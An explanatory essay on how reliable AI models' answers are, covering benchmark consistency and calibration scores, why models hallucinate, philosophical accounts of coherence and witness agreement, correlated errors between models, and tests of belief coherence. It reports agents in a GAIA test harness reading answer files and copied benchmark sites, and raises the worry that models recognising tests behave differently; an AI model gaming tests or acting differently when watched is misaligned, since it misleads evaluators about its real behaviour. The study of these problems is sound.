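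High consistency doesn't imply high accuracy. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, an agent that answered 71.5% of the questions correctly has an outcome consistency of 0.70, and one that answered 20.0% correctly has 0.72. The weaker agent is consistent mostly because it keeps failing. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of attempting a task.

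### Rewording the task and breaking the tools

To test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each task in five ways. The rewrites imitate the writing of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words, but keep the request the same. Prompt robustness is an agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent at the top of the leaderboard scores 0.84, which means its accuracy falls by about a sixth when the tasks are reworded.

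Several models lost much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so if it slightly misreads a request it often still takes the same action, whereas an agent on the open web may start an entirely different search. A general assistant is closer to the second case, because its users write whatever occurs to them and it isn't confined to a short list of replies.

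The agents seemed to cope much better with broken tools, though the test may have been gentler than it sounds. The researchers injected faults such as timeouts and error messages into 20% of the agents' tool calls, and most agents did nearly as well as before. In their published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only about one time in ten, so roughly 2% of an agent's calls would end in an unrecovered fault.

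Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability (which concerns stated confidence) into the combined score. This score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

That conclusion depends partly on how the combined score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of it, and 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.92 for robustness, so that third has almost no room to rise. The separate scores are more useful, and they support the narrower claim that even recent, accurate models often fail tasks they can do.

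The evidence also applies only indirectly to the woman's question, because it concerns tasks with many steps, where one early slip can ruin the result, and she wants a single reply. The τ-bench set is so small that one task changes the score by nearly four percentage points. For each benchmark the researchers used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and they warn that another might give different results. Their temperature setting probably made the agents look more consistent than the same models would be in a chat assistant that samples its answers. The leaderboard is therefore not a reliable estimate of her risk, but the results do show that she can't infer consistency from accuracy.

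### Whether stated confidence picks out the errors

A system that is wrong one time in ten would be much less dangerous if it flagged its errors. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. They point out that ordinary users can do the same, while more sophisticated methods need a model's internal numbers, which companies usually withhold.

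They compared these ratings with the results in two ways. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence:

Calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |share correct in the group − average confidence in the group|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence for half its answers and 60% for the other half. If 70% of the first half and 60% of the second half are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. The weighted average gap is 0.1, so the calibration score is 0.9.

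Discrimination is the ability of the ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers took every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counted how often the success had the higher rating:

Discrimination = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence) / (all pairs of a success and a failure)

Confidence ratings can be scored on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Random ratings would score about 0.5, and perfect ones would score 1. A system can do well on this measure and badly on calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy, or the reverse. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. An assistant that claims 30% for every right answer and 20% for every wrong one is badly calibrated,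 but a user who knew this pattern could avoid every error.

The predictability part of the combined score uses the Brier score, which rewards both qualities. It equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) across all the tasks. The assistant that always claims 70% confidence scores 0.79. One with the same accuracy that claims 95% when right and 30% when wrong scores 0.97.

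Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Calibration scores on Princeton's leaderboard range from 0.36 to 0.93 and are mostly higher for more accurate agents. But a model's score can rise without any improvement in its self-assessment. An agent that always claimed 95% confidence would score 0.25 if it were right 20% of the time and 0.85 if it were right 80% of the time. Some of the progress may therefore come from confident models being right more often. This can't explain all of it, because the best agents' confidence ratings fit their results better than a constant 95% would.

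Discrimination doesn't benefit from accuracy in this way, and it has improved much less. Leaderboard scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, barely better than chance, while the least accurate scores 0.57. GPT-5.5 scores 0.74, which means that a randomly chosen success would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about three times in four.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models could raise their accuracy somewhat on GAIA by withholding the answers they rated lowest. On τ-bench, this helped most models no more than withholding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Newer models are generally improving at this on τ-bench, but some of the most recent have got worse on GAIA.

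If the woman asks her assistant how sure it is and it replies "95%", she learns only a little. Based on these results, the figure may be close to the system's average success rate but still be a poor guide to whether this answer is wrong.

### Why models guess

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors in two stages, one for each phase of training.

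In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns some false answers from false statements in the text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make errors even if every statement in that text were true.

Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors, and the task is to say which are which. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We count a statement as "judged true" if its probability is above a certain threshold. If the model judges badly, it must also write badly:

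error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. For birthdays, the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold, and pre-training tends to make it small. For example, when a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a calibrated model has to spread its probability over the whole calendar, because no pattern connects people with their birthdays, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

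Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of a sample that consists of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. So if many birthdays appear only once, the text is probably missing many others, which the model is likely to get wrong.

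This helps to explain why assistants do well on common topics and badly on related but obscure ones, as Magnus found. The training text mentions two very common medicines again and again, as it does a capital city, but a rare pair may appear in a single case report or not at all. Drug interactions are less arbitrary than birthdays, though. A model can learn that certain types of drug usually interact, so the birthday figure would probably overstate the errors.

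None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a model in that direction but often hasn't, which they blame on how benchmarks are scored.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so tuning a model for high scores will produce one that guesses. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while another answers 60, gets 48 right and declines the rest. The first has higher accuracy, 50% to 48%, but the second is right 80% of the time when it answers, which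 is the figure a user needs when deciding whether to trust an answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it also gave slightly fewer correct answers. The questions are obscure (one asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president), so these error rates don't apply to everyday use.

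The same paper tests a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, because the procedure sometimes discarded a correct answer. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the remedy out.

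Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. When t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and would do better to abstain, which scores 0. In their tests, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the questions stated such a rule. In ordinary use, though, an assistant can adjust to the stakes only if it has some indication of them and has been trained to respond to it.

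The account of how guessing starts is convincing within its assumptions, but the claim that benchmarks keep it going is less secure. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they first published it, and they put much of the blame on leaderboards that developers are free to ignore. Benchmarks evidently encourage guessing, but they do not force a company to sell a model that guesses, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, while the old scoring was still standard.

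### What a user can establish by checking

Test questions are not a sample of what people actually ask, so it would help to know how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use. Reports of individual failures don't show this. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references that don't exist and an invented court quotation. They point out that accounts of such failures rarely record how much people used the system, and without that number nobody can calculate a failure rate. Ten known errors in a hundred answers would be a much worse record than ten in ten million.

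A user could try to measure the error rate herself. Suppose she puts questions to her assistant, checks the replies against a reliable reference, and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that she can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

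| Answers checked, all correct | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five correct answers out of five are very little evidence that an assistant is reliable. Even 60 out of 60 are compatible with an error rate of about 5%, because a system that was wrong one time in twenty would still answer 60 questions without a mistake about 5% of the time. For larger numbers of answers with no mistakes, this upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers. One mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

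The calculation is also valid only if she chose her questions at random from the kind she cares about. Questions about medicines she already knows would not be a random sample, because those medicines tend to be common. If she worries that the assistant might call a dangerous pair safe, only dangerous pairs count towards the 60. Few people would look up that many, since it is much more work than looking up the one pair they need to know about, but a hospital or a consumer organisation could do it once for thousands of users.

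### Whether the record carries over to the next answer

Even a large test may mismeasure a system's ability if it contains errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because another team had found errors in the other 24, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answer keys. Accuracy and calibration were both significantly better on those 26 tasks than on the full set. When an answer key was wrong, an agent that answered correctly and confidently was marked wrong, which lowered its accuracy score and made it look overconfident.

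The software that runs a test can raise or lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. When the Princeton researchers audited their scaffold for GAIA, they found three ways for an agent to get at the answers. The correct answer to each question was in a file that the agent could open. Some file paths contained the benchmark's name. The tasks also required web browsing, so agents could visit sites that had copied the whole benchmark, and in many cases they went straight to one. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common sites. They also found that agents had failed every task with a certain type of spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked the code to open it.

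The file paths raise a further worry, because a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, which would make its results poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Taking a name out of a path removes one clue, but a system may still recognise a well-known question by its wording. Testers can reduce the risk by writing new questions that look like ordinary requests. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate fresh versions of their tasks, which would also make it harder for an agent to find the answers online.

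The system may also change after the test. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that engineers should document every change to the model, its instructions or its tools and retest whatever the change affects. Their example is a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The language model may be the same one that passed the test, even though the documents it searches have changed.

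A newer model is not necessarily a safer choice either. Princeton reports that all the new models in its latest round of results were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 had a better combined score than the model before it. One model can also vary considerably between tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. This score also reflects how much the model's methods and costs vary.

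Test results from before an update are still some evidence about the new version, since developers seldom rebuild everything at once. How strong that evidence is depends on what they changed, which users usually don't know. A short repeat test would catch a large decline. If the error rate had jumped from 1% to 10%, a test of 30 new questions would find at least one mistake 96% of the time. If it had risen only to 3%, the test would find at least one about 60% of the time, and a single mistake would not prove that the system had got worse, because the old version would have made at least one in 26% of such tests.

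## When agreement among answers is a sign of truth

The woman with the two medicines won't look up sixty pairs of drugs, but she can easily ask the assistant again. Suppose she asks in five new conversations and it answers "safe" every time. Most people would find that reassuring, but Magnus thought that asking one chatbot several times leaves a user little better off than asking once. Whether he is right depends on why the answers agree.

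### What coherence is

A system's answers are coherent when they fit with one another. Suppose one of her medicines is an antibiotic and the other a blood thinner. The assistant says in one conversation that they are safe together, in another that the antibiotic doubles the amount of blood thinner in the body, and in a third that twice the normal amount causes dangerous bleeding. These answers don't fit together, though each may be fluent and stay the same every time the question is asked. If the second answer had been that the antibiotic has no effect on the blood thinner, the three would fit, but that answer might be false.

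Erik Olsson reviews attempts to define this fit more exactly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (last revised in 2025). C. I. Lewis proposed in 1946 that a set of statements is coherent if each becomes more probable when the others are true. Laurence BonJour used several criteria in 1985. On his account, the beliefs in a coherent system do not contradict one another, and none is held alongside a belief that it is improbable. They also support one another, do not divide into unconnected groups, and leave few anomalies unexplained. BonJour says little about how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

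BonJour needed the definition for coherentism, a theory of justification that offers a way out of the endless chain of reasons that troubled Durán and Formanek. In his view, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, because the system is coherent, and a single belief is justified by belonging to it. Reasons therefore do not form a chain.

One objection to treating coherence as a sign of truth is that a good detective novel is coherent too. Coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it is hard to see why a coherent system should match the world, and any such system could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. For example, Jones and colleagues made GPT-4.5 argue for the wrong answer instead of the right one just by changing its hidden instructions. A model could presumably write equally orderly cases for "safe" and "dangerous".

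Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as the belief that there is a tree outside the window. Coherence then strengthens support that comes from somewhere else. This theory is more modest, but it is more useful here because it lets us ask how much the agreement adds. BonJour later moved away from his original theory.

### Agreeing witnesses

Lewis answered with the example of several rather unreliable witnesses who independently give the same account of an event. Each report is weak evidence, but together they can make the account very probable, because "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". There are a great many false stories a witness could tell, so two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one.

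For example, suppose there are 101 equally likely suspects and two witnesses who each name the culprit only 30% of the time. Their errors are independent and fall evenly on the 100 innocent people. Both will name the culprit 9% of the time, and both will name the same innocent person about 0.5% of the time. So if they name the same person, that person is about 95% likely to be guilty.

The argument fails if the witnesses have copied from each other. Lewis thought it also fails if the witnesses have no credibility of their own. BonJour disagreed, and held that independent agreement would be enough even then. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that on the usual definitions Lewis was right. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two reports of it. If a report alone leaves the probability of A where it was, the witness must be equally likely to make it whether A is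 true or false. If the witnesses are also independent, the chance of getting both reports is the product of their separate chances, so it too is the same whether A is true or false. Therefore:

P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

Five people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will sometimes all say "yes", and this tells us nothing.

In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, the philosopher William Roche denies that such results show that coherentist justification is no guide to truth. He reads BonJour as saying only that a single report leaves what it asserts as likely to be false as true. But if there were 101 suspects, a report that raised the probability of one suspect's guilt from 1% to 50% would already be strong evidence. Roche's reading therefore saves BonJour's claim by giving the witnesses the credibility that Lewis asked for.

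### Why more coherence does not guarantee more truth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are credible and independent. As an invented example, we can compare two sets of three claims, where a different witness makes each claim in a set. Before anyone speaks, the chance that all three claims are true is 10% for either set.

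| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that exactly one claim is false | 30% | 10% |
| Chance beforehand that exactly two are false | 0% | 80% |
| Chance beforehand that all three are false | 60% | 0% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from good witnesses | 77% | 85% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from poor witnesses | 31% | 29% |

Good witnesses are ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false, and poor witnesses only twice as likely. With good witnesses, the main danger is a single false report, which is more common in Set 1, so Set 2 is more likely to be true. With poor witnesses, several false reports at once are also a serious danger, and Set 2 is slightly less likely to be true. Coherence depends only on what the witnesses say, not on how reliable they are, so a measure of coherence has to rank the two sets the same way in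 both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 from a simpler case, in which two witnesses say the same thing. Their agreement is stronger evidence that they are reliable when the claim is improbable, but such a claim is also less likely to be true to begin with. Whether the agreement makes up for this depends on how likely the witnesses were to be reliable before they agreed. Olsson showed that any measure that scores some cases of full agreement above others will sometimes give the higher score to the claim that is less likely to be true given the testimony.

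Some philosophers dispute the assumptions behind these proofs, especially those about what must be held equal when two sets are compared. Even if the proofs are sound, Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that the more coherent set is usually the more probable one, on nearly all the measures of coherence philosophers have proposed. Incoherence is also a useful warning, since two answers that contradict each other can't both be true.

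### Five identical answers

The woman's five answers all agree, so their weight as evidence depends on how credible they are and whether their errors are independent. Assume that "safe" and "not safe" were equally likely before she asked, that the assistant is right 80% of the time whichever is true, and that none of the five conversations affects another.

If the errors are independent, each run has its own 20% chance of being wrong. All five runs are right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Given that they agree, the chance that the answer is right is:

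0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.999

If the errors are fully shared, the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer is right for 80% of questions. The second to fifth answers add no evidence, so the probability that the answer is right stays at 0.80.

She doesn't know which of these describes her assistant. Suppose she thinks them equally likely:

(½ × 0.328 + ½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.328 + ½ × 1) ≈ 0.85

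The figure is much lower than the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.999 because the agreement is itself evidence that the errors are shared. An assistant with shared errors always agrees with itself, while one with independent errors would give five matching answers only about a third of the time. Five matching answers therefore raise the chance that her assistant has shared errors from 50% to 75%.

More matching answers then lower the probability. On the same assumptions, it is 0.86 after three matching answers, 0.82 after ten, and 0.80 after twenty. That is where she started, because by then she can be almost certain that she is hearing one answer repeated.

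Perfect run-to-run consistency may help testers, but a user learns nothing by asking such a system twice.

### Asking the same model again

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2023, a method in which a model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common answer. They meant it to raise accuracy, and it does. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that engineers have since also used the amount of agreement as a confidence score for deciding whether to accept an answer or pass the question to another model.

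Two answers can agree in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Software groups answers that imply each other, and then calculates:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers with meaning k. If ten answers all mean "safe", H is 0. If five mean "safe" and five mean "dangerous", H is about 0.69. The method is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It is not designed to catch an error that a model repeats.

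Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question that a model had got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. Across nine model sizes in the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. On four models, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with discrimination scores of 0.82 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. For self-consistent errors, the scores were only 0.36 to 0.54. This was almost inevitable, because answers that never vary get the lowest possible entropy whether they are true or false.

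Ding measured how well agreement works as a confidence score. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course put hard science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. Agreement predicted correctness weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On the science questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of trials, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36% of those cases.

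Nobody recorded which versions of the models the students had used, some of the official answers may be mistaken, and GPT-4.1 is an old model by now. But in a small repeat with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did without being more accurate. Ding also asked three Claude models 48 of the science questions, ten times each. Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where it agreed with itself at least 80% of the time, and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 on 20%.

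Some of the agreement had little to do with science. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of the 48 questions he tried. Both GPT models avoided option D whatever it contained, which in Lewis's terms is a habit shared by the witnesses and unrelated to the event.

Newer assistants often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might be expected to make their errors more varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite. He used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so that nothing else about the model changes, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem would coincide:

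C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the average of C from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger. The average rose in all ten comparisons, over five sets of problems. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. So a user is better off with reasoning switched on, but repeating a question is less likely to expose the errors that remain.

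### Asking a different model

Asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same question gives less independent confirmation than a user might hope, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so consulting only the best models makes the answers less independent.

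More recent studies also found that models' errors are correlated. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Counting weak models equally with strong ones would explain part of that gap, but the vote should have done much better if the errors had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast events. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because those forecasters answered different questions.

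Tan and colleagues describe self-consistent errors as rarely shared between models. Their finding and Kim and colleagues' can both be true, because they cover different sets of questions. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, but those questions include ones that Llama got right. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. The woman needs to combine the two findings. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, both right on 75% and both wrong on 15%, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data. They will then agree on a true answer for 75% of questions and on a false one for 9%, so an answer on which they agree is right about 89% of the time. If the questions each model got wrong were independent of those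 the other got wrong, it would be right about 96% of the time.

So Magnus was a little too pessimistic about asking several chatbots. A second model can catch some errors that the first would keep repeating, and Tan and colleagues improved their error detector by adding evidence from another model. But the gain is smaller than it looks to someone who treats each assistant as an independent source. A drug reference that pharmacists compiled from clinical evidence would probably share fewer of the assistant's errors, which would make it a more useful check than another assistant.

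### Agreement as a sign of a view

People also use coherence to judge whether someone has a view at all. If a doctor gives the same advice on Monday and Friday, and her other advice fits with it, we conclude that she has made up her mind, but we don't count the repeated advice as a second opinion. For this use of coherence, the answers should come from a common source and not be independent.

When an assistant repeats the same error in every sample, the agreement is therefore good evidence that something stable lies behind its answers, but not that they are true. Researchers often confuse stability with truth. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which proposes another way to measure variation in meaning, treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. That inference is reasonable,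 but agreement is weaker evidence that a stable belief exists, since Ding's models sometimes agreed on a letter without having a stable belief about what it stood for.

It is also disputable whether standards of coherence apply to language models. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

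On one view, a model fresh from pre-training is arational, meaning that norms of rationality such as coherence don't apply to it. Its internal states may represent the world, but their function is to help predict text, so a false state that predicts text well is not defective. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, so these states are not beliefs. The training text also contradicts itself constantly, so a model that learned it faithfully would be incoherent too. If developers then train the model to be truthful, truth can become the standard for its internal states, which makes them beliefs. Those beliefs should be coherent, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

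Hofweber and colleagues also need a way to say how strongly a model believes something. They propose asking it "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probability of all the ways of saying yes, as(p), with the probability of all the ways of saying no, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model would agree with a claim p with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise evade the question, its degree of belief in p, or credence, is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A rational believer's credences in p and not-p should add up to 1. The argument for this comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.75 that two drugs are safe together and 0.45 that they are not. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would have a smaller total squared error whether or not the drugs were safe, so a model that is supposed to aim at truth should not have the original pair.

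The weak point is the claim that developers train for truth, since their methods can also encourage sycophancy and guessing. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from raters may connect a model only to what the raters think is true. They also warn that their measure captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lied. Their conclusion is best read as a conditional claim that coherence is a fair demand on an assistant to the extent that its training aimed at truth.

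Even then, an incoherent assistant may be reproducing the contradictions in its training text rather than simply being irrational. Hofweber and colleagues think that only models trained on text of known coherence could separate the two explanations. Whatever the explanation, if the assistant tells the woman her medicines are safe and then describes a dangerous interaction between them, she has a reason to doubt it, whether or not it believes anything. Asking it the same question five times may reveal only a habit. To find out whether its answers reflect a view, somebody would have to vary the wording and the context and ask about what follows from each answer, as recent tests of belief in language models do.

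## Whether current models' answers hold together

A pharmacist who thinks two drugs are probably dangerous together will advise against combining them, give a high figure if asked for the risk, and refuse to bet that the combination is harmless. Researchers have begun to test whether language models' answers are consistent in this way, and their results seem to conflict.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements often broke the rules of probability, in some of the same systematic ways that people's do. Newer models at least pass the simplest test of coherence, which is to repeat a question and look for contradictions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) did this with questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a changed answer. Frontier models, the most capable available, rarely contradicted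 themselves. Models trained further on one narrow task often did, so retraining a model for a special purpose may make it less coherent. A harder test is to ask different questions that bear on the same belief.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases. They tested whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers about a case.

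The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a short profile of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of a Werewolf game, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read the design of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

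For each patient, three of the questions asked how likely the disease was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 put four decision rules in three different ways. For example, the model might have to

- screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%,
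- decide on screening when missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient, or
- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

These are the same decision. If the chance of disease is 25%, the bet gains 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average, so a model that gives the patient a 25% chance should answer yes to all three. If the bet won only 2 points, it would lose 0.25 points on average, and the model should decline.

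Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model. Let z be the hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and let P be the chance that the language model says yes to a given decision question. They assumed that

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient. Together they determine the level of belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and β alone determines how sharply the answers change around that level. If that level is 20% and β is 4, the language model says yes about 76% of the time when its belief z is 25% and about 4% of the time when z is 10%. If β is 1, the figures are 57% and 31%, so its decisions depend only loosely on its belief. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. When a question asks for a probability, the statistical model treats the answer as a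 noisy measurement of z.

They estimated these quantities on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test patient, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is like the discrimination score for confidence ratings but measures how often the predictions put two patients in the right order. Chance is again 0.5. Predictions for the strongest models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60–90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

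In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model without one of the three domains or one of the three ways of presenting a decision, and then used it to predict the answers they had left out. The strongest models' answers remained predictable, but weaker models' answers were much less so. Weaker models also tended to need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This inconsistency had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

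In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. If the woman with the two medicines asks a strong assistant how likely the combination is to harm her, the figure should therefore be a good guide to what it would advise if she asked in another way. But the figure may still be wrong. The concordance score compares a model's answers with one another, not with the patients' diagnoses, so a model that greatly overestimated every patient's risk could score just as well.

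The hidden number also depends partly on what the model happens to write while reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model could therefore reach different degrees of belief in two conversations about the same medicines, with its later answers in each conversation fitting the belief it had reached there. In a blog post, Wilder asks whether the belief in such a case would belong to the model, the model with its instructions, or the model with a whole conversation behind it.

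These results don't prove that the models have beliefs. A hospital's formula for kidney risk, combined with a few cut-off points, would pass the test perfectly, and nobody thinks a formula believes anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The woman doesn't need to settle that, because she only wants to know whether the answers are consistent with one another. It matters more to her that every test case concerned a single yes-or-no question and supplied all the evidence at once, whereas she might remember halfway through the conversation that she takes a third tablet.

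### Changing beliefs and placing bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested how seven models respond to new evidence, using 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models.

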